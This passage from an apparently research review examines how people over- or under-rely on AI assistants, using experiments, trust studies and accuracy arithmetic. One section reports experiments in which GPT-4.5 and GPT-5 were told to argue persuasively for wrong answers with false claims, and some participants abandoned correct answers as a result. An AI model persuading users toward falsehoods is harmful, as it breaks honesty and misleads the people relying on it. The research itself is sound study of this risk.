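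The experiments cannot really separate surrender from automation bias. Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chat, received a wrong answer and followed it, which happened in 73% of the cases with wrong advice. Researchers who study automation bias would call the same behaviour an error of commission. Showing that people had stopped thinking would require evidence of what they did between reading the advice and answering, since a person can also think about a wrong answer and find it convincing.

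The test questions make this especially hard to judge, because the wrong advice was the answer many people would have given anyway. In Study 1, people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong, and people with the chat got 69% wrong when it was set to give wrong advice. Some of those who "surrendered" may have had the same wrong answer in mind before they opened the chat.

Shaw and Nave argue that feedback helps separate cognitive surrender from a belief that the AI is accurate, since seeing its errors should weaken that belief. With feedback and a reward, people still followed wrong advice in 58% of cases, which is some evidence for a deeper habit of deferring. However, a person who is stuck on a question may reasonably follow an assistant that has been right half the time. Cognitive surrender is a plausible explanation of over-reliance, but the experiments provide much better evidence that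 people over-rely on AI than that surrender is the reason.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can also choose not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Across five experiments, some participants could see an AI's answers and others could not. Everyone could leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

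The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so this error rate is weak evidence about AI assistants in general. In this study, following the model's advice was nearly always a mistake, although participants could not be expected to know that.

In Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. Despite attempting more questions, people who could ask the AI answered only 9.2% correctly across the conditions in which money did not depend on accuracy, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, and that some participants gave up right answers they knew or could have reached.

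In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, even though the people with AI were right much less often.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in some search engines. People who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI. The effect therefore did not depend on people asking for advice.

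Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They did not report a measure of trust, so the experiments do not show whether skeptics would have said "I don't know" more often. It is also untested whether people would be as reluctant to say this with an assistant that is usually right, when they would have less reason to say it.

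### Money, feedback, effort and time

Three of the research teams varied what was at stake, with different results.

Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus of 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either type of error. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed unattainable, or that people were already doing their best at a hard task.

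In Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one and changed nothing when someone declined to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined and the percentage they answered correctly.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
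| **Study 2:** no money at stake | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| **Study 2:** money at stake | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| **Study 3:** no money at stake | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| **Study 3:** money at stake | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| **Study 4:** no money at stake | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| **Study 4:** money at stake | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Financial incentives made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but they were still much less accurate than people without it. In Studies 2 and 3, where they could choose whether to see the advice, they also asked for it less often when money was at stake. Deferring to the AI lost people money. In Study 2, they could have answered "I don't know" to every question without losing anything, but the rates imply that people with AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without it.

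The largest improvement came in Study 3 of Shaw and Nave, where some participants earned 20 cents and entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without reward or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%. If they had only been more skeptical of all advice, they would have rejected more right advice too, so this is evidence that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

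Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The combination also raised accuracy on a question answered without AI from 42% to 64%. People who can solve more problems themselves are more likely to recognise a wrong answer, which may account for much of the improvement.

The effort required to correct an answer can also affect how readily users reject it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also marked fewer correct figures as wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller analysis.

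*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that theory predicts people will rely more on AI under time pressure, but that the evidence is ambiguous and may depend on the task. In Study 2 of Shaw and Nave, a limit of 30 seconds per question cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Yet people under time pressure opened the chat no more often than people with unlimited time, and they followed wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%).

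Under time pressure, the share of cases in which someone consulted the chat, rejected its wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6%. The share in which someone rejected the wrong answer but still failed rose to 14%. The pressure seems to have left people about as willing to doubt the AI but less able to replace its answer with a better one.

### What the link with trust can establish

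In three studies, people who trusted or liked AI more accepted more wrong answers when checking emissions figures, reading code or solving reasoning puzzles. The studies used different questionnaires and groups of people, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the researchers compared people who already differed and did not change anyone's trust, so skeptics may have done better for some other reason.

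There is only weak evidence that ability explains any link between skepticism and better results, though capable people might both trust AI less and make fewer mistakes. In Study 1 of Shaw and Nave, trust had only small correlations with fluid intelligence and need for cognition. Among the students in the study by Pitts and colleagues, trust was almost unrelated to self-rated understanding of programming (.10). But those self-ratings did not predict appropriate reliance either, so they may be a poor measure of skill.

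It is harder to tell whether skepticism affects results or results affect skepticism, because Pitts and colleagues and Shaw and Nave asked about trust only after the task. Beck and colleagues asked a week before it, so their study is the best evidence that skepticism comes first. However, they measured a general attitude, their data came from the 39% of survey respondents who went on to do the task, and most of the scored figures in that task were wrong.

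The findings are therefore more useful for predicting who will miss errors than for deciding how to train people. An organisation that knows its AI makes many mistakes could reasonably expect its most enthusiastic reviewers to miss more of them. But telling those reviewers to be skeptical might not make them as accurate as people who were already skeptical, because they might reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes in advance and choosing a mix of reviewers. They add that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

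## When does doubt help, and when does it cost accuracy?

Doubt helps when the assistant is wrong so often that the errors a skeptical user avoids outnumber the right answers they reject. A skeptical user can beat a trusting one by several points when the assistant is right 57% of the time, but the same user can finish ten points behind when it is right 95% of the time. A user who can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is different from being ready to doubt, does well in both cases.

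### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting

Suppose a task has only two options, such as marking a figure as correct or incorrect. The final answer is right if the user accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one, so

final accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Here a is the assistant's accuracy, h is the share of correct outputs the user accepts, and f is the share of wrong outputs the user accepts. The over-reliance rate is f, and the under-reliance rate is 1 − h.

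In a study by Pitts and colleagues, students working on Python problems accepted 97.6% of a chatbot's right recommendations and 86.0% of its wrong ones. The chatbot was right on 8 of the 14 problems. Using these as realistic values for a trusting user, the formula gives 0.571 × 0.976 + 0.429 × 0.140, or about 62%. A hypothetical skeptical user who accepts 85% of right outputs and 55% of wrong ones would score about 68% with the same chatbot.

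With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the trusting user is instead the more accurate one, at about 93% compared with about 83% for the skeptical user. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the skeptical user catches about 15 more of them than the trusting user. But the skeptical user also rejects about 120 more of the 950 right answers.

The two users do equally well when

a = (difference in f) ÷ (difference in f + difference in h)

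which is 0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.126), or about 71%. Below that level of assistant accuracy the skeptical user wins, and above it the trusting user does. The figure applies only to this pair. If the skeptical user accepted 95% of right outputs instead of 85%, the break-even point would rise to about 92%, because doubt would cost so much less.

The calculation assumes that h and f stay the same as the assistant improves, which is probably not quite true. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite earlier research in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. A skeptical user who noticed that an assistant was nearly always right might doubt it less and so lose less than ten points. A better assistant's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would raise f for everyone.

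### When rejecting a wrong answer is not enough

When a task has more than two options, the formula also needs a recovery rate, r, which is the share of rejected wrong outputs that the user replaces with the right answer:

final accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − f) × r

Among the programming students, appropriate reliance averaged 61.8% and final accuracy 61.2%, which implies a recovery rate of about 0.9. Students who saw that the chatbot had misread the code could usually work out what the code would do.

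With a recovery rate of 0.5, doubt helps much less. The break-even point between the trusting and skeptical users falls from 71% to 55%. With the chatbot that was right on 8 of 14 problems, the skeptical user goes from six points ahead to about half a point behind. This may partly explain why skeptical people had no clear overall advantage in Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles. People working without AI solved fewer than half of those puzzles, so many who rejected a wrong answer probably had no better answer to replace it with.

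### Discrimination and threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their threshold for accepting an answer. The theory assumes that right answers are more convincing on average, but that some wrong answers are very convincing and some right ones are unconvincing.

The discrimination index, d′, is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong answers make. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, expresses this distance in standard deviations. A user whose d′ is zero cannot tell right from wrong at all. In the simplest version of the theory,

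d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the trusting user, d′ is 1.98 − 1.08 = 0.90. For the skeptical user, it is 1.04 − 0.13 = 0.91. The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the skeptical user simply needs more convincing.

A discerning user accepts 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.9. The table shows each user's final accuracy, in percent, on a two-option task with four assistants. The last row is for someone who accepts every output.

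| | Assistant right 57% of the time | 71% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusting user** | 62 | 73 | 81 | 93 |
| **Skeptical user** | 68 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| **Discerning user** | 80 | 85 | 88 | 93 |
| **Accepts everything** | 57 | 71 | 80 | 95 |

The discerning user is much more accurate than the other two with the worst assistant and no less accurate with the best one. But when the assistant is right 95% of the time, accepting every answer is more accurate than any of the three users. To improve on the assistant, a user must reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is difficult when there are 19 right answers for every wrong one.

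The best threshold therefore depends on the assistant. With the 57% assistant, a user with a d′ of 0.9 can score at most about 68%, which the skeptical user already does. With the 95% assistant, a user with the same d′ does best by accepting practically everything. The discerning user could score nearly 96% with that assistant, but only by accepting more answers, both right and wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that a user who rejects too many of an assistant's answers cannot improve on its accuracy, whichever answers they reject. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, anyone who rejects more than 10% of its answers must be rejecting more right ones than wrong ones. The skeptical user rejects about 16%, so they would be less accurate than the assistant even if they rejected every wrong answer.

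Luck matters more when there are only a few questions. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an assistant gets seven out of ten answers right and a user rejects three at random, the user still has an 18% chance of outscoring the assistant. A user who does could easily conclude that they are good at spotting errors.

### Changing the threshold without improving judgment

If an intervention makes people reject more wrong answers, it may have made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only less willing to accept any answer. To find out which, researchers have to check whether people also rejected more right answers.

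*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared different roles for an AI in decision-making. When the AI acted as a devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer, people relied less on wrong output but also rejected more correct output. This happened whether the AI performed well or badly, as one would expect if people had a higher threshold for accepting its output. When the AI performed badly, having it act as an analyst reduced both kinds of error, which a change of threshold alone cannot do.

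Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the AI was right 57% of the time and some participants saw explanations of its recommendations. The shares they report imply these acceptance rates, in percent.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 67 | 50 | 59.5 |
| **Explanation highlighted gendered features** | 63 | 48 | 58.0 |
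| **Explanation highlighted task-relevant features** | 66 | 55 | 56.9 |

Explanations that highlighted gendered or task-relevant features did not help people tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones. Highlighting gendered features made people more doubtful of both. Highlighting task-relevant features made the AI look more reasonable, and people accepted more of its wrong recommendations but no more of its right ones.

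In another reanalysed experiment, the AI was correct about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations accepted about 85% of its correct recommendations and 87% of its wrong ones. Because they could not tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, their rejections lowered their accuracy to 61.5%, about six points less than if they had accepted everything.

These two problems need different remedies. Someone who can tell good AI answers from bad ones but accepts too many needs a higher threshold for acceptance, while someone who cannot tell them apart needs better information or more knowledge of the subject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring the problems separately by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task. It divides their losses into a part due to relying too much or too little and a part due to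 failing to tell when to rely on the AI.

### How often the assistants in the experiments were wrong

Experimenters need errors to study, so they usually include far more of them deliberately than they would accept in a tool they used themselves. The table lists the AI's accuracy in several of the main experiments and how much better a skeptical user would do than a trusting one at that accuracy.

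| Task | AI's answers that were right | Skeptical user's predicted lead |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering details of films | almost none | about 31 points |
| Checking emissions figures | 43% | 12 points |
| Answering factual questions | 50% | 9 points |
| Solving reasoning puzzles | 50% | 9 points |
| Predicting the output of Python code | 57% | 6 points |
| Checking details taken from science articles | 70% | less than 1 point |
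| Mixing coloured water with a headset | 81% | −4 points |

The predictions assume a recovery rate of 1, so they overstate the value of doubt in tasks where people could not find the right answer themselves. They illustrate outcomes for two particular users and do not estimate what happened in each study. But they show how much the choice of error rate matters. In the first five experiments, general doubt would have improved accuracy even for people with no special ability to spot errors.

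A link between skepticism and accuracy in these studies can't be assumed to hold for an assistant that is usually right. If 95% of the figures that participants checked in the study by Beck and colleagues had been correct, those with less favourable attitudes to AI would probably still have missed fewer errors. But they might well have been less accurate overall, because they also rejected more of the correct figures.

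The findings about over-reliance carry over better. Accepting 86% of wrong answers is a poor record whatever the assistant's accuracy, though it does less damage when wrong answers are rare. In every 1,000 answers, the trusting user submits 43 of the assistant's errors with the 95%-accurate assistant and 369 with the chatbot the students used.

The same assistant can also be above the break-even point on some questions and below it on others. It might be right 98% of the time about common grammar and 60% of the time about minor court cases. A user who doubts every answer equally will be too suspicious of the grammar answers or too trusting of the legal ones.

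### When one kind of mistake costs more

All mistakes count equally toward accuracy, but accepting a wrong answer is often worse than rejecting a right one. For example, when an assistant says two drugs are safe together, a pharmacist who wrongly rejects the statement may make the patient wait for an alternative, but one who wrongly accepts it may harm the patient.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L times as much as rejecting a right one. The trusting and skeptical users then break even when

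a ÷ (1 − a) = L × (difference in f) ÷ (difference in h)

With the 95% assistant, the left side is 19, and the two users break even when L is about 7.7. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the skeptical user does better despite being ten points less accurate. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the trusting user does better by a wide margin.

By the same reasoning, whether a user should accept a single answer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the user should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If it is nine times as harmful, the user should accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right.

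### When a check is worth the effort

Users can also check an answer before they accept or reject it. Since a check may miss an error, it is worthwhile only when

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking

Suppose an assistant summarises a contract, and a mistake in the summary would cost the user £400. The user thinks there is a 5% chance of a mistake and a 60% chance that reading the relevant clauses would reveal it. Checking the clauses is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £400 = £12. If this takes a quarter of an hour and the user values their time at £20 an hour, the check costs £5 and is worth doing.

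The second term, the chance of catching a mistake, is easy to overlook. A user who knows little about contracts might catch a mistake only 10% of the time, which makes the same check worth £2 to them. They would do better to ask someone who understands contracts, if the fee is low enough, or to avoid relying on the summary. Web searches had a similar weakness in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

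Checks can also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose reading the contract would persuade the user to reject a correct summary 2% of the time, and each such mistake would also cost £400. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × £400 = £7.60, which reduces the check's value from £12 to £4.40, slightly less than the check costs.

The chance of error in the rule is the chance for the particular answer, and this is where discrimination pays. Imagine 100 such summaries, five of them wrong. The user finds 20 of them suspicious, and four of the five mistakes are among those 20. A check on a suspicious summary is worth £48, and a check on any of the others is worth only £3. (These figures leave out the risk of rejecting right answers.)

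| | Cost of checking | Expected losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check none** | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| **Check all 100** | £500 | £1,200 | £700 |
| **Check the 20 suspicious ones** | £100 | £960 | £860 |

Checking everything is much better than checking nothing, so a generally skeptical user does well here. Checking selectively is better still, but only because the user's suspicions were informative. If the 20 summaries had contained just one of the five mistakes, the average for a random choice, checking them would have gained only £140.

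Pitts and colleagues describe a proposal by Vasconcelos and colleagues that users unconsciously weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits, and accept the answer when the effort seems too great. But their estimates can be badly wrong. A user who believes that an assistant makes mistakes 1% of the time, when the true figure is 20%, will skip many worthwhile checks.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

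Before chatbots, much of the concern was that people doubted algorithms too much. In five studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) let people bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. The model was more accurate than the humans in every study.

In Study 1, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had performed. Some first saw how the model did on 15 students. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a human.

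Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The study's design may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the emissions experiment, in which early errors made no difference to how people handled later figures. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true outcome after each forecast, which made the model's errors obvious. They also made people choose one source for all ten predictions, so people could not follow the model on some students and overrule it on others.

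Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency, with people relying more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they had read that it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they had read that it came from other people.

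The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than the human. The aversion appeared after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes. The papers also make different comparisons, and someone can prefer an algorithm to another adviser while still preferring their own judgment to both.

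People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues note that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway toward it. Their algorithm's advice averaged 415 people's guesses, so it should have received more weight than one person's, yet people moved less than halfway. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied even less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

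Whether people prefer an algorithm to a human also depends on what they know about the algorithm's record. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed data from a study that had reported a general preference for human medical providers. Patients preferred the human when both had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

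### Do people and AI do better together?

Someone who accepts every output is exactly as accurate as the assistant, so over-reliance alone cannot make a user less accurate than the assistant. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone on a two-option task, they are rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. Comparing people, AI and the two together is therefore a good test of whether doubt is reducing accuracy.

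*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

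Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was more accurate than people (g = −0.54), but the combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
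| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| **Classifying pictures of birds** | 73 | 81 | 90 |

On the hotel reviews, the formula implies that people rejected four more right answers than wrong ones for every 100 reviews. On the birds, they rejected at least 17 more wrong answers than right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. This is plausible and fits the idea that people need to know a subject to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the experiments they combined were not designed to test it.

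Their data also end in mid-2023, and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Combining people and AI appeared to help with tasks such as writing or drawing (g = 0.19), which are closer to what many people use chatbots for, but with only 34 results the gain was not statistically significant.

### Recent evidence of too much doubt

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and fake reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. The study looked at how people responded when their own judgment differed from the AI's, which happened in about a third of cases.

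People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, with a strong bias towards keeping their own answers.

This resistance lowered accuracy because the AI was usually right when it and the person disagreed. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and people rejected its answer in about two-thirds of them, or 14 of every 100 cases overall. Disagreements in which it was wrong made up 13%, and people switched to its answer in a fifth of them, or fewer than three of every 100 cases overall. In these datasets, rejecting right answers was a much bigger problem than switching to wrong ones.

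People accepted roughly 82% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, including cases in which they agreed with it from the start. These rates are very close to those of the hypothetical skeptical user, who does worse than the assistant alone when the assistant is right more than 75% of the time. By the same rough arithmetic, people would have gained three or four points by accepting every answer.

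How much a user should doubt the AI when they disagree also depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose that on a two-option task the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the AI will be right in 18 and only the user in 8, so the user should side with the AI when they disagree, unless they have a reason not to. If both are right 80% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, and Berger and colleagues find that a neutral threshold is then best.

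People did not seem to adjust in this way. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, barely better than guessing, yet people relied on the AI too little. The researchers found no systematic difference in thresholds between strong and weak performers, although weak performers had much more reason to defer.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie, so no one has to judge advice. When the researchers simulated this procedure with the existing data, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It needed a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

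The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 of people who received advice. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for accepting the AI's answer, which helped because the AI was usually right. Lowering the threshold would not have helped with an assistant that was wrong half the time.

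These results are very different from those of the programming students, who accepted nearly everything the chatbot recommended. Some of the difference comes from the measure, since Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, while Pitts and colleagues counted every answer that matched the chatbot's. Some may also come from timing. The students saw the chatbot's recommendation straight away, but in six of the ten datasets people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which Schoeffer and colleagues warn can anchor people to their first guess.

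The AI systems also differed. Most of the ten datasets involved systems that gave a label or a probability, and only one involved a language model, the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5. The students' chatbot explained its answers in fluent prose. People who keep their own view when an AI gives only a label may be more easily persuaded by a written argument, but we can't tell from Berger and colleagues' data whether they are.

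## Does trust follow an assistant's real accuracy?

People learn to rely more on an accurate assistant than on an inaccurate one when they soon find out whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, participants in two experiments were about as likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. People's experience with an assistant on one kind of task also shapes what they expect from it on the next, and an update to the assistant can make what they have learned out of date.

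### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size. (The answer is day nine, not day five.)

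They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window and answered each one again. In Experiment 1, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

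Some people would switch even without good advice, because they had only guessed the first time. Jones and colleagues therefore set a chance baseline for each participant:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the participant's confidence before the conversation, from 0 to 1. Someone who was certain would never switch by chance, and someone with no confidence would switch half the time. The fifth question in Experiment 1 was one the participant had felt especially unsure about. Confidence on it averaged 21%, so the baseline averaged 40%. The baseline rests on an assumption about how people guess, since no group in the experiment answered again without advice.

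The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, they adopted the advisor's answer 95% of the time if the advisor had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right. Only the difference between the always-right and never-right groups was statistically significant on this measure.

The students had clearly learned something, but they still followed an advisor that had made four errors in a row much more often than the 40% baseline. Students in that group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, though most of them had just followed it.

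Students' uncertainty about the fifth question probably explains some of this. On the earlier questions, where they had felt sure of their answers, the never-right advisor's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth (counting only conversations in which it disagreed with them). The feedback may also have made students doubt themselves. By design, two of their first four answers were wrong, although they had been 91% confident on average.

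### What happens without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who did not learn the right answers. On the fifth question, they adopted the advisor's answer 90% of the time if the advisor had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had never been right. Their reliance did not change systematically over the five conversations either.

Jones and colleagues expected people to pick up indirect signs of a bad advisor, such as contradictions or claims that conflicted with what they knew. Students did pick up some, and estimated that the always-right advisor made errors less often than the other two. In their first conversation, when the advisor disagreed with them on a question they felt sure about, they adopted its answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. But resisting false claims on some questions did not make the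 never-right group any warier of the advisor on the fifth. The researchers suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

Resisting false claims also depended on knowing the answer. Across the four experiments, when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, AI advisors were about as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones. At 90% confidence, right answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Confidence mostly protected people who were already right, but people tend to ask an assistant about things they are unsure of.

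Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so differences between their students might have explained the contrast. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. They also made the fifth question much harder for the advisor by using the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The chance baseline was about 3%. Half the students had a conversation with the advisor, while the others saw a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows the percentage who gave up their right answer.

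| | Advisor always right before | Advisor never right before |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, with feedback** | 67 | 21 |
| **Conversation, no feedback** | 38 | 48 |
| **One-line message, with feedback** | 25 | 6 |
| **One-line message, no feedback** | 19 | 16 |

The paper's abstract presents the figures in the first two rows as the main result of all four experiments, but they come only from the fifth question of Experiment 3. The gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so the advisor's record had no detectable effect without feedback, and the figures are not evidence that people prefer a bad advisor.

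The advisor's record mattered for both one-line messages and conversations. People may therefore treat a good record as a simple clue that the next answer is right, while arguments may add separately to the advisor's influence.

A good record also made the advisor's first error more harmful. Among students who received feedback and whose advisor had been right until then, two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the advisor gave a wrong one. Their experience had given them good reason to expect another right answer. Trust that matches an assistant's average accuracy gives little protection against a particular mistake, because spotting it requires telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

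Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained". That fits Experiments 1 and 2, where students who were unsure followed the advisor about 90% of the time unless feedback showed that it had been wrong. It fits Experiment 3 less well, because students who received feedback on an advisor that was always right followed it 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who received none. The researchers did not plan to test this difference, but it is large for groups of about 50 people. When people have strong views, feedback confirming that an assistant was right may well make them rely on it more.

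### AI and human advisors

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisors, who were other participants in the study. The researchers recruited US adults instead of students, gave everyone feedback, and used advisors that had been right either always or half the time. On the fifth question, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. They adopted human advisors' answers 51% and 45% of the time, a difference too small to show that the advisors' record mattered.

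According to the abstract, participants trusted AI advisors more than human ones, "83% vs 65%". Those figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's 50% of the time.

This is not a fair test of whether people trust AI more than they trust human experts. The human advisors had no special knowledge, and in about half the conversations they had to argue against the answer they had first given. Some defended right answers with nonsense, such as claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants who later learned that such an advisor had been right may reasonably have thought the advisor was just lucky.

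### How far these results apply to ordinary assistants

Companies do not normally instruct their assistants to defend wrong answers as persuasively as possible, and no popular assistant is wrong every time. The group whose advisor was right half the time is closer to ordinary use, though still far from it. Users may find ordinary errors easier to resist, because an assistant not told to defend a claim may back down when they object. These errors could also be harder to notice if they come with fewer false supporting claims.

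GPT-4.5 abandoned its assigned answer in roughly 9% of the conversations in which that answer was wrong, while GPT-5 never did. The difference was partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 did so most often, but they think GPT-5 also follows instructions more strictly. They tested the effect of removing feedback only with GPT-4.5.

Participants also had no money at stake and held five short conversations in one sitting. People who use an assistant for months have many more chances to learn about it. Whether they learn depends on how often they find out whether an answer was right or wrong.

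### Why feedback is scarce

People mostly ask an assistant about things they do not already know, which makes it hard for them to notice errors. Jones and colleagues add that outcomes often arrive too late for users to learn much from them, as with financial or dietary advice. Many outcomes also have several causes, so someone whose job application fails cannot easily tell whether the assistant's advice on the cover letter was the reason. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

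The feedback people do get can be misleading. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a user notices a quarter of its errors and assumes everything else is right. In 100 answers, the user notices five of the 20 errors, so the assistant appears to be right 95% of the time. Even a user who reasons logically and counts carefully could make this mistake, and more use would only make them surer of the wrong figure.

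People who trust an assistant check its answers less, so they have fewer chances to discover that they trust it too much. Early errors made no difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions task, perhaps because people missed many of them. But feedback combined with a reward seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles.

### How fast beliefs change

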